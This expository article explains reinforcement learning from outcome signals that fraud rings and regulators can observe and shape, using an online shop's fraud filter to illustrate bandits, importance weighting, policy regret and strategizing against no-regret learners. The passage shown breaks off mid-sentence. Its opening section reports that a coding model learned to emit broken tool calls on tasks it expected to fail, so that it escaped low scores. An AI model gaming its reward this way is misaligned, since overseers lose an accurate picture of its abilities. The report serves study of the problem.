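# Reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes that adversaries and institutions can observe and shape

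## How a learner's reward comes to depend on people who are watching it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts how it acts to raise its score. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the program (the agent, or learner) observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state, and it learns by changing that policy.

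In a board game, the rules set the reward, and no outsider can alter it. Many commercial and public systems instead take their reward from something that happens in the world after the program acts, such as a bank reversing a payment, a programmer accepting a suggested line of code, or an inspector finding unpaid tax. Other people help produce this kind of reward, called an outcome signal, and some of them care a good deal about what the program does next.

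### An online shop and a fraud ring

An online shop might use a program to approve or refuse orders. When the program approves a good order, the shop earns its margin. When it approves an order placed with a stolen card, the shop ships the goods, and some weeks later the real cardholder notices the charge and disputes it. The bank then takes the money back from the shop. The program learns of fraud through this reversal, called a chargeback. Meanwhile, a fraud ring places orders, notes which ones are approved, and plans its next batch accordingly.

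The shop is invented, but Manapat describes the same cycle in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. Criminals steal card numbers in bulk and sell them for $5 to $20 each. A smaller-time buyer uses one to order a television and resells it. The dispute arrives a week, two weeks or two months after the sale. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), writing from the travel site Booking.com, expect a blocked fraudster to keep modifying the attack until it succeeds.

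If each order is independent of the others, the shop faces a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The learner has to explore, which means trying options that look worse to find out whether they are. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) notes that an algorithm that always chooses the first option cannot discover that the second is better. In the shop's case, a refused order earns nothing whether or not it was fraudulent, so the program learns nothing by refusing it. If the program accepts the order, it sees the result and already knows that refusing would have earned nothing. Exploring therefore means accepting some suspicious orders and paying for the frauds among them.

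The shop could train its program once and leave it unchanged. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this "train-then-fix" and argues against it wherever a reward keeps arriving after release. The alternative is online learning, in which the operator repeatedly updates the system from data gathered while it is in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has already done this at scale. It trained the model behind its Tab feature on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. The feature received more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor released new versions of the model throughout the day.

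Whatever the schedule, the program maximises the reward that somebody wrote down, which may differ from what the shop wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as a gap between a true objective $r^*$ and a measured proxy $\tilde r$. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designers wanted. If the shop counts only the chargebacks that arrive within 30 days, the program may learn to favour orders whose disputes tend to arrive on day 40, even with no fraudster involved. Something similar happened with Composer, Cursor's coding model. Its training process at first discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), the model learned to avoid bad scores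 by emitting broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

### Regret, and opponents who react

To judge a learner one needs something to compare it with. The usual measure is regret: how much less the learner earned than the best single option would have earned on the same sequence of rewards. Write $r_t(a)$ for the reward that option $a$ offers in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the option the learner picked. Regret after $T$ rounds is then

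$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

Suppose the shop chooses each morning between a strict filter and a lenient one. Its regret for the year is how much more it would have earned from the same orders by using the same filter every day, whichever was better overall.

An opponent is any party that observes the learner and changes its own behaviour in response, even if it isn't hostile, as with a regulator. Theoretical work also uses the word for whatever generates the rewards, and divides these opponents into oblivious and adaptive ones. An oblivious opponent fixes its behaviour in advance, so the reward in round $t$ depends on the learner's choice in that round and on nothing earlier. With an adaptive opponent, the reward may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Adaptive opponents need not be malicious. Slivkins's examples include readers whose tastes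 shift with the articles a news site shows them, and customers who buy a new product at a discount, grow to like it and tell their friends.

Regret is a sound measure against an oblivious opponent, but not against the ring, which reacts to the filter the shop uses. Suppose the shop ran the lenient filter all spring and the ring flooded it with crude orders. The strict filter would do very well if replayed against those same orders. But if the shop had been strict from January, the ring would have sent different orders, built to get past a strict filter. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one series of moves while the player secretly makes another. They propose policy regret instead, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted.

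### Counting what the learner rarely sees

A shop that refuses every suspicious order cannot tell how many of them were fraudulent. It can estimate the number by letting a small random share through, and Manapat gives an example with a share of 5 per cent. Each suspicious order that gets through receives a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, because it represents 20 similar orders, 19 of which, on average, were blocked. An order that was certain to pass keeps a weight of 1. This method, importance weighting (Slivkins calls it inverse propensity scoring), divides each observed result by the probability of observing it, so that rarely observed cases are not undercounted.

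In Manapat's hypothetical example, a program flags 100,000 payments out of a million. The random draw lets 5,000 of the flagged payments through, and 4,000 of these prove fraudulent. Weighting each of these frauds by 20 gives an estimate of about 80,000 frauds among the flagged payments. Another 10,000 frauds went through unflagged, so the program catches roughly 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 per cent. Without the weighting, the count would be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29 per cent.

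The estimate is correct on average because a result $r$ that the learner sees with probability $p$ enters the sum as $r/p$ when seen and as zero otherwise, and $p \times r/p = r$. But the estimate is noisy. The variance of that single entry is $r^2(1-p)/p$, or $19r^2$ at $p = 0.05$ and $99r^2$ at $p = 0.01$. Letting through a larger share of suspicious orders reduces the variance but increases fraud losses. Manapat refines the method by letting through many payments just above the blocking threshold, where the program's predictions are least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those it scores as near-certain fraud.

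Reweighting works only if the probability is above zero and the system records it correctly, and Slivkins lists incorrect recording among the things that often go wrong in practice. Another limit matters more for the shop. Slivkins proves that weighted records give a fair estimate of how another policy would have done on the same rounds, provided that an oblivious opponent fixed the rewards. The ring sent its orders in response to the policy the shop was running, so reweighting them cannot produce the orders it would have sent in response to a different policy.

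### Four ways the world can respond

Most reinforcement-learning methods assume a fixed environment. In the standard model, as Gazi and colleagues define it, the probability of each reward and next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the date or earlier history. Old data therefore stay valid, and more data bring the learner closer to the truth. Behdin and colleagues say the fixed-environment assumption rarely holds in deployment, because of the agent's own actions, outside changes in the environment, changing goals and novelty. For a learner that relies on outcome signals, it helps to sort the cases instead by what has happened to the outcome.

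#### Someone falsifies the report

A customer receives her television and tells her bank that she never ordered it. The shop's loss is real, but the record now wrongly shows a stolen card, and the program learns to treat orders like hers as suspicious. In a clearer case of manipulation, an insider deletes chargebacks from the file before the program learns from it, so the ring's orders look like good sales. Reward tampering is the deliberate altering of a learner's rewards in order to steer it. Much of the theory calls this reward poisoning, as in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), while Wang and colleagues use "reward tampering" for models that interfere with their own scoring.

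The records no longer match the events, even though the buyers, the goods and the true rate of fraud may not have changed. More data of the same kind therefore only makes the learner more confident in a wrong estimate. Importance weighting makes the problem worse, because a false report counts 20 times if the order had a 0.05 probability of passing, and 10,000 times if the probability was 1 in 10,000. Behdin and colleagues explicitly limit their case for never-ending learning to settings where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and they name click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. Treating clicks and acceptances as reliable is a large assumption when they come from people with a stake in the result.

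#### Someone changes behaviour, and the true outcomes change

The fraud ring notices that small orders from long-standing accounts are approved, so it buys old accounts and places small orders. The resulting chargebacks are accurate, but small orders from old accounts, which were safe in March, are no longer safe in May. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) attributes this problem to the standard methods for building decision rules, which assume a stable relationship between people's behaviour and the outcome of interest, even though using the rule gives people a reason to break that relationship.

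Some of these changes in behavior are good for the shop. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) uses Kleinberg and Raghavan's distinction between gaming, which changes what the decision-maker measures without changing the underlying quality, and improvement, which raises the quality itself. Buying old accounts is gaming, while securing an account because the shop refuses unsecured ones is improvement, since it makes fraud on that account less likely. Both make the old data misleading, and because chargebacks arrive late, the program's newest evidence describes tactics from some weeks back. Faster updating is not a simple fix. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) observes that people who face a quickly reacting algorithm tend to anticipate its reaction, so in effect they move first and the algorithm follows.

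#### An institution changes the rules

Institutions can change a learner's reward or its allowed actions even when thieves and customers behave as before. If a card network moves the liability for certain frauds from the shop to the bank, the same fraud has a different reward for the shop's program. If a legislature forbids using postcodes to decide whom to serve, the program loses an action it relied on. An average over data from before and after such a change is accurate for neither period. A shop can repair some of the damage if it has logged the whole outcome and not only the reward, as Slivkins advises, because it can then recompute its past rewards under the new liability rule.

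A rule change that would have happened whatever the program did is another outside disturbance, but the regulator acts as an opponent when it changes the rules because of what the program did, for instance after complaints that the shop refuses nearly everyone from one district. The shop then cannot treat the rules as fixed when it looks for the best policy, because its choice of policy affects which rules it faces.

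#### The learner's own decisions hide the outcome

The program's decisions can bias its training data even when nobody reacts to them. If it wrongly refuses every order from some town, it never gets a record of a good order from that town, so the mistake survives each round of retraining. This is the problem of selective labels. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) find the same pattern in hiring, where employers learn only about the people they hired, and in predictive policing, where the police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Even if the environment stays fixed, the records are not a fair sample of it. Importance weighting can correct this sampling bias, but it can't correct for a false report, a new tactic or a new law.

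A team running such a system can easily confuse these cases. Manapat describes a team that retrains its model after a year of blocking, with the same features and algorithm, and finds that the new model performs much worse than the old one. He says that fraudsters do adapt, but that the drop is so large because the old model had been blocking the payments that the new one needed for training. A team that blamed the drop on adaptation would look for new fraud tactics when it needed a random sample of blocked payments.

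Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops, many of them about fairness, and sorted them by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. The papers that included strategic behaviour all dealt with people changing themselves or their observable features, and none dealt with people strategically changing the outcomes on which the system later trains.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

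Mathematical theory can cover every opponent of a given type, including ones nobody has met yet, and can prove that some guarantees are impossible. But its results are harder to connect to practice. Gazi and colleagues note that nobody can observe true regret in a real deployment, because computing it requires knowing the best policy, and that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic for ordinary cases. In controlled experiments, researchers can run the same learner with and without an opponent and attribute the difference to the opponent. However, they usually build the opponent themselves, and people are hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues, who train a coding model, find it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Some experiments recruit real people, as *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* did with 1,557 participants in Kenya.

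Field data record the behavior of real fraudsters, taxpayers and rivals, but they seldom show what would have happened under another policy. The events of interest can also be rare; Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Developers' own reports are often the only account of what happens inside a commercial product, including specific hacks and fixes. But developers choose what to measure and which episodes to publish, so a reported failure is stronger evidence that the failure occurs than the lack of a report is evidence that it does not.

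## What can be guaranteed against an opponent that reacts

Each morning the online shop chooses between its strict and lenient filters, and it wants a rule that does well whatever orders arrive. The standard rule is EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002. It assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1, but nothing about where the rewards come from.

### EXP3 step by step

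EXP3 keeps a weight $w_t(a)$ for each of its $k$ options, and every weight starts at 1. Each round then has four steps.

1. EXP3 turns the weights into probabilities, $p_t(a) = (1-\gamma)\,\dfrac{w_t(a)}{\sum_b w_t(b)} + \dfrac{\gamma}{k}$. Here $\gamma$ is the small share of choices that it makes purely at random, so no option's probability falls below $\gamma/k$.
2. It draws an option $a_t$ with those probabilities and collects the reward $r_t(a_t)$.
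3. It estimates every option's reward by importance weighting. The estimate $\hat r_t(a)$ is $r_t(a)/p_t(a)$ for the option it drew and zero for the others.
4. It multiplies each weight by $\exp(\gamma\,\hat r_t(a)/k)$, so only the drawn option's weight changes.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.1$ and the shop draws the strict filter on the first morning and earns 0.6. The probability of that draw was one half, so the estimated reward is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The strict filter's weight rises to 1.062 and its probability to about 51.4 per cent. Suppose that months later the lenient filter's probability has fallen to its minimum of 0.05, and EXP3 happens to draw it. The same reward of 0.6 now gives an estimate of 12 and raises the lenient filter's weight by 82 per cent in one step, so an option that did badly early on can recover.

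With a suitable $\gamma$ and a fixed number of options, EXP3's expected regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Arora and colleagues quote the bound as $\sqrt{7Tk\log k}$, which is about 3,100 for two filters and a million rounds. Theorists usually ignore constants, which gives 1,000, or a thousandth of a point per round. They call such regret sublinear because it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

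In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. If two filters differ by 0.001 a round, it takes about $1/0.001^2$, or a million, noisy observations to tell which is better. By then a learner that guessed wrong has lost 1,000, which is the square root of a million.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that a deterministic learner cannot achieve sublinear regret against an adaptive opponent. Suppose there are two options. An opponent that knows the learner's rule can predict each choice, make it worth 0 and make the other option worth 1. After $T$ rounds the learner has earned nothing, while one of the options would have earned at least $T/2$ if chosen every round. EXP3 draws its choice at random, so the opponent can know the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

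### Low regret with low earnings

EXP3's $\sqrt{T}$ bound also holds against adaptive opponents, but it bounds ordinary regret, which may not be what the shop needs. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, warn that such results are easy to misunderstand for this reason. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be a reward that depends on the whole history of choices. Ordinary regret compares it with $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$, which changes only today's choice.

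Suppose the fraud ring stays away the day after the shop uses the strict filter. On that day the strict filter would earn 0.6 and the lenient one 0.8, because the lenient filter turns away fewer good customers. The day after the shop uses the lenient filter, the ring floods it with orders that get past both filters, and the shop earns nothing with either. The ring is also absent on the first day.

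A shop that stays lenient for a year earns 0.8 in total, while a shop that stays strict earns 365 × 0.6 = 219. The lenient shop's ordinary regret is still zero, because from the second day on the strict filter would also have earned nothing on the orders the lenient shop received.

EXP3 would drift towards the lenient filter here rather than find the strict one, because the lenient filter earns at least as much today whatever happened yesterday. Arora and colleagues describe a similar learner that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". It keeps choosing an action to which the opponent responds by making every option as bad as possible, so its regret stays low even though it does badly.

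The same thing happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat counts as a failure when judged by ordinary regret, because its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

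Policy regret corrects the comparison by replaying the opponent's reactions as well:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

The first sum is what the shop would have earned by using filter $a$ every day, against a ring that had seen only filter $a$. For the lenient shop, the formula gives 219 − 0.8 = 218.2. Against an oblivious opponent, the two kinds of regret are equal.

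Other hindsight measures have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) examines the competitive ratio, which is a policy's earnings divided by the most anyone could have earned from the requests that arrived. Suppose a seller has one item and the first buyer offers a penny. If the seller accepts, a second buyer appears and offers a pound; if the seller refuses, nobody else comes. Accepting earns a hundredth of the hindsight optimum and refusing earns none of it, so even the best available policy scores badly. The paper proves that the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero, even with only two periods and a randomised seller.

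### An opponent that remembers the first move

Policy regret is the right measure for the shop, but no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that looks only at the learner's first choice. Before the first round, the learner knows nothing about its opponent, and it must choose some action $y$ with a probability $p$ above zero. If it chooses $y$, the opponent makes every later reward 0, whatever the learner does; otherwise, every later reward is 1.

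The learner's expected shortfall is then about $pT$. With two options, the learner must choose one of them with probability at least one half in the first round, so some opponent of this type makes the learner lose half of the reward it could have earned. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all options give the same reward after the first round. Better exploration cannot help, because the first choice determines the loss before the learner has any feedback.

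Arora and colleagues describe a second opponent, which exploits EXP3 in particular. EXP3 calculates its probabilities from its past observations, so an opponent that sees the same data can calculate them too. The opponent sets the loss on each option equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing evenly, and with two options it loses about half a point per round indefinitely. A player who stuck to either option would lose much less, because the probability the opponent calculates for that option, and therefore the loss on it, would fall.

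### One filter per block

Both opponents need a long memory. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the current choice and the $m$ choices before it. Arora and colleagues then make EXP3 work without changing its four steps. They divide the $T$ rounds into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau > m$. EXP3 draws one filter at the start of each block, and the shop uses it until the block ends. EXP3 then receives the block's average reward as if the block were a single round.

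During the first $m$ rounds of a block, the ring may still be reacting to the previous filter. After that, it remembers nothing but the current one, so the shop sees what this filter would have earned if it had always been in use. If $R(J)$ is EXP3's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\,R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

With a million rounds and blocks of 100, EXP3 now plays 10,000 "rounds", one per block. Again ignoring constants, its regret over them is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. Each unit of that regret stands for a block of 100 real rounds, so the first term is about 10,000. The second term is $10{,}000m$, because each of the 10,000 blocks starts with $m$ unrepresentative rounds. The last term covers an incomplete final block and is at most 100.

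| Block length | Number of blocks | Cost of learning slowly | Cost of the opponent's lagging reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | about 3,200 | 100,000$m$ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000$m$ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 31,600 | 1,000$m$ |

For $m = 1$, a block length of 100 balances the two sources of regret. The total is of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, instead of the usual 1,000. With constants included, the bound for two options is about 43,000, compared with 3,100 for EXP3's ordinary regret. The designer does not need to know $m$, provided the blocks are longer than $m$, but knowing it helps. For $m = 30$, the total is about 310,000 with blocks of 100 and about 62,000 with blocks of 1,000. If the designer adjusts the block length to $m$, regret grows with the cube root of $m$ instead of in proportion to $m$.

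### Why the cost cannot fall much below $T^{2/3}$

Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could get back to $\sqrt{T}$. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no method can, even against a very mild opponent that fixes all its rewards in advance and only deducts 1 point each time the learner changes its choice. Because the deduction depends on the learner's current and previous choices, this counts as an opponent with a memory of one round.

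In this construction, the earnings of both filters rise and fall together along a random path, and one filter always earns slightly more. For a million rounds, the gap is about 0.01 points per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. A shop that stays with one filter cannot tell whether high earnings come from the filter or from the shared path, so it has to switch and compare. To detect a gap of 0.01, it needs about $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ switches, which lose it 10,000 points. If it switches much less often, it cannot identify the better filter, and it loses on the order of 10,000 points from the gap over a million rounds.

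An ordinary random walk would soon leave the range from 0 to 1, and an earlier proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had to let the losses drift outside it. Dekel and colleagues avoided this by setting each round's level to that of an earlier round plus a random step. They choose the earlier round by writing the current round number in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Over a million rounds, every level is then a sum of at most 20 random steps and is very likely to stay within range. Each switch also gives the learner at most 20 informative comparisons.

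The result describes how fast regret grows and is of little use for any particular horizon. With its explicit constants, the bound for two options and a million rounds is only about 6. But it does settle whether EXP3 needs the blocks at all, which Arora and colleagues had left open. Dekel and colleagues prove that any algorithm with EXP3's $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee can be made to switch nearly $T$ times, so without blocks EXP3's policy regret against this opponent grows almost as fast as $T$.

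*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since established the exact rate for this opponent, $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$ for a fixed number of options, which is slightly better than plain blocks achieve. Gan's algorithm also works in blocks, but it switches a few times at random moments within each one and gives more weight to observations close to a switch, where a comparison is most informative. The result covers switching costs with rewards fixed in advance, but not every opponent with a short memory.

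The hard case depends on rewards that are correlated over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each round's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret returns almost to $\sqrt{T}$, with very few switches. Correlated rewards are plausible, since a shop's takings, for example, vary with the season. An opponent whose behaviour is stable over time is easier to learn against, and the results for longer games rely on that stability.

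### Games with several steps

So far the shop has made one choice per round. In practice it handles several orders from the same account, and its decision on one order affects what can happen on later ones. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies this case. In a Markov game, both players act at each step, and their actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. An episode lasts $H$ steps, there are $S$ states, and the learner has $A$ actions and the opponent has $B$.

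Suppose an account can be new, verified, established or disputed, and the shop can approve an order, ask for identification or refuse. With five orders per account, there are $S = 4$ states, $A = 3$ actions and $H = 5$ steps. A policy assigns an action to each state at each step, so there are $3^{20}$ policies, or about 3.5 billion.

The opponent chooses its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's, so a memory of $m = 1$ now means that the opponent reacts to the learner's current policy and ignores earlier ones. The results below omit constants and logarithms.

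| Opponent | Policy regret over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | at least $T$ |
| Remembers $m$ policies | at least $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ |
| Remembers $m$ policies, stationary | at least $\min\{T, A^{HS}\}$ |
| Remembers 1 policy, stationary and consistent | at most $H^3S^2AB + \sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}$ |
| Remembers $m$ policies, stationary and consistent | at most $(m-1)H^2SAB + \sqrt{H^3SAB}\,\big(SAB(H+\sqrt S)+H^2\big)\sqrt{T/d^*}$ |

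The first row is the first-move argument again, with a policy in place of a single action.

In the second row, a short memory is no longer enough. The bound applies even to an oblivious opponent that uses only a handful of policies, as long as it can switch between them arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The learner never knows which policy it faces and has only a few steps to find out before the episode ends. The bound still grows with the square root of $T$, but the factor multiplying it is exponential. In the underlying theorem, the bound is $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$, where $L$ is the number of policies the opponent uses.

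A stationary opponent, as in the third row, applies the same reaction rule in every episode, but that rule can be arbitrary. Nguyen-Tang and Arora construct an opponent that lets the learner earn a reward only when it plays one secret policy. Each failed attempt rules out only the policy tried, so the learner may have to try all 3.5 billion.

Consistency, assumed in the last two rows, removes this difficulty. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same action in a given state at a given step, a consistent opponent behaves identically there under both. If the opponent has a longer memory, the condition applies to sequences of policies. The learner can then learn the opponent's reaction to each combination of state, step and action separately, which in the example means $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ reactions instead of 3.5 billion.

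For $m = 1$, the algorithm estimates these reactions and the game's transition probabilities from past episodes. It keeps every estimate that fits the data reasonably well and plays the policy with the highest predicted return under any of them. If the policy earns less than predicted, the new data rule out some of the estimates.

An opponent with a longer memory takes $m-1$ episodes to adjust to each change of policy, so a second algorithm changes policy rarely. It runs in long phases and discards policies that perform too poorly compared with the others. The quantity $d^*$ in its bound is, roughly, the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. If some situation arises in one account in a thousand, $\sqrt{1/d^*}$ multiplies the main term by about 32. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that such a penalty is unavoidable but could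 not prove it.

These $\sqrt{T}$ bounds do not contradict the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound, even though a bandit problem is a Markov game with one state and one step. The $\sqrt{T}$ bounds assume stationarity, whereas the opponent in Dekel and colleagues' lower bound changes the rewards from round to round.

These results require the learner to see every move the opponent makes, but no shop can see everything a fraud ring does. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) drops this requirement. The learner never observes the opponent's actions and receives only signals that depend on a hidden state. Policy regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

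The algorithm plays one policy per phase, discards the first $m-1$ episodes while the opponent settles, and uses phases of 2, 4, 8 episodes and so on. After every further episode it tests whether the data have refuted the model behind its current policy, and if so it ends the phase early. The test matters because the same approach on a fixed timetable has policy regret of at least $T/4$ in an example from Arora.

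Without full visibility, the guarantee requires three conditions: the opponent's reaction rule must stay fixed, its response must be smooth (small changes in the learner's behaviour produce only small changes in the opponent's), and a short run of signals must reveal enough about the hidden state. Arora also covers opponents whose memory fades by a constant factor $\gamma$ per episode instead of stopping at a cutoff. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the effective memory is about 10 episodes, and over a million episodes each phase needs a warm-up of roughly 145 episodes. These results bound how much data the learner needs, but finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even when the learner knows the model.

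### Would a fraud ring or a regulator meet the conditions?

None of these papers studies a real fraud ring or regulator, so what follows is reasoning about how such opponents probably behave.

A fraud ring's knowledge of a shop goes stale as its members and stolen cards turn over, which resembles a fading memory. But a ring that opened 500 accounts during a lenient week can still use them a year later. Liu and colleagues show that even a player that looks back only one round can carry old information forward through its own actions. For example, a ring may attack today because it attacked yesterday, without remembering the lenient day that started the attacks. They prove that this can rule out sublinear regret in their setting. They therefore assume that the influence of earlier history decays exponentially once recent play is the same. The 500 accounts would also violate that assumption.

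An opponent can react slowly and still have a long memory. A ring that takes a week to respond may respond to everything the shop did up to a week ago. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) nevertheless treats an opponent that adapts only after a delay as having a limited effective memory. The paper's bound also concerns ordinary regret, which would not show a shop that its own policy had attracted the attacks.

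Even a limited memory can be too long for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose a ring reacts to the shop's last 60 days, and the shop chooses a filter daily for 1,000 days. The best block length is then about 160 days, and the bound on policy regret, ignoring constants, is about 935 out of a possible 1,000 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Choosing hourly would not help, because $T$ and $m$ would both grow 24-fold and the bound would remain the same share of possible earnings. That share depends on how many times the opponent's memory fits into the life of the system, which is about 17 here.

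Stationarity is doubtful for a ring that is also learning. If it buys better software in June, it will react differently to the same filter in July.

Consistency looks even harder to defend. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call it natural for self-interested opponents, who have no reason to respond arbitrarily, but a self-interested ring that plans ahead can have good reason to violate it. If the shop tightens its checks on established accounts but not on new ones, the ring has less reason to open new accounts, so its behaviour changes at a step where the shop's did not. The same happens when a ring with limited resources moves its attacks from a channel the shop has closed to one still open. The theory tolerates small departures from consistency, with a guarantee that weakens by an amount proportional to $T$. But shifting attacks elsewhere is a basic tactic and probably not a small departure.

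A regulator fits some conditions better than others. Its reaction rule may be stable for years and then change with a new law or government. Its memory is long by design, since past violations often increase later penalties, and a regulator that withdraws a licence comes close to the opponent that never forgets the first move. Smoothness fails if the regulator opens an investigation once refusals in a district pass a fixed percentage, because a tiny change in policy can then trigger a large response. If each reaction takes a year, the shop also has few rounds to learn from. But regulators, unlike fraud rings, usually publish their rules, so a shop can work out much of a regulator's reaction by reading the rules rather than provoking it.

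## How an opponent profits from knowing the learning rule

Regret measures how well the learner does, but a fraud ring cares about its own takings. If the ring knows how the shop's program turns past results into future choices, it can steer those choices. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much such an opponent can earn. In their model, the two sides play the same game $T$ times, and each round's payoffs depend only on the two moves made in it.

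The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. It is the most the opponent could earn per round by committing first to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of moves, if the learner then chose its best reply.

An opponent can get almost that much from any learner with sublinear ordinary regret by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The learner then faces an environment that never changes, and it settles on the best reply. If two replies tie for best, the opponent shifts its mixed strategy slightly so that the one it prefers becomes strictly better. Every other reply then earns the learner less, so a learner with low regret can choose them only rarely. The argument requires that the learner have no redundant actions. An action is redundant if some mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well.

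To earn more, the opponent needs a learner that behaves predictably. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) defines the class of such learners as mean-based, meaning that they almost always play the option with the highest total reward so far. More exactly, a learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if it plays an option with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that option's total trails another's by more than $\gamma T$. Common variants of EXP3 are mean-based, as is multiplicative weights, a close relative of EXP3 for learners that see the reward every option would have given.

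### Top for 5,000 rounds, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues use a small game to prove that mean-based learners are vulnerable. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff, then the learner's. The payoff of 0.01 is $\sqrt\gamma$ for $\gamma = 0.0001$.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

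The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it cannot achieve this by committing to a strategy. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right and always gets 0 when the learner plays Left, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

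Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and the opponent plays Top for the first 5,000 and Bottom for the rest. With $\gamma T = 1$, the learner almost never plays a column once it falls more than one point behind the leading column. For each column, the table shows what the learner would have earned so far by playing only that column.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
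|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −100 | 0 | Left |
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | Left or Right |
| 7,500 | −2,450 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | (the game ends) |

During the first half, Left builds up a 50-point lead over Right, and Mid falls 5,000 points behind. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round, so the learner moves to Right after 50 rounds. Mid is the best reply to Bottom and gains a point per round, but it catches up with Right only as the game ends.

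The opponent earns nothing when the learner plays Left and 2 in each of the 4,950 rounds when it plays Right. That totals about 9,900, or an average of 0.99 per round over the whole game. The definition doesn't specify what the learner does while two totals are close, which happens mainly in the first 100 rounds. Even if every such round goes as badly as possible for the opponent, it averages about 0.97.

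The learner has almost no ordinary regret. It gains 50 points on Left, loses them again, and then earns 0 per round on Right. The best single columns in hindsight, Mid and Right, would also have earned 0. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) analyzes the same timetable under pessimistic assumptions about the unclear rounds, and its bound on the regret comes to about 150 points here. Policy regret is just as low because the opponent fixed its whole plan in advance, which makes it oblivious.

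Swap regret does register the loss. It measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing each option, wherever it played it, with some other option:

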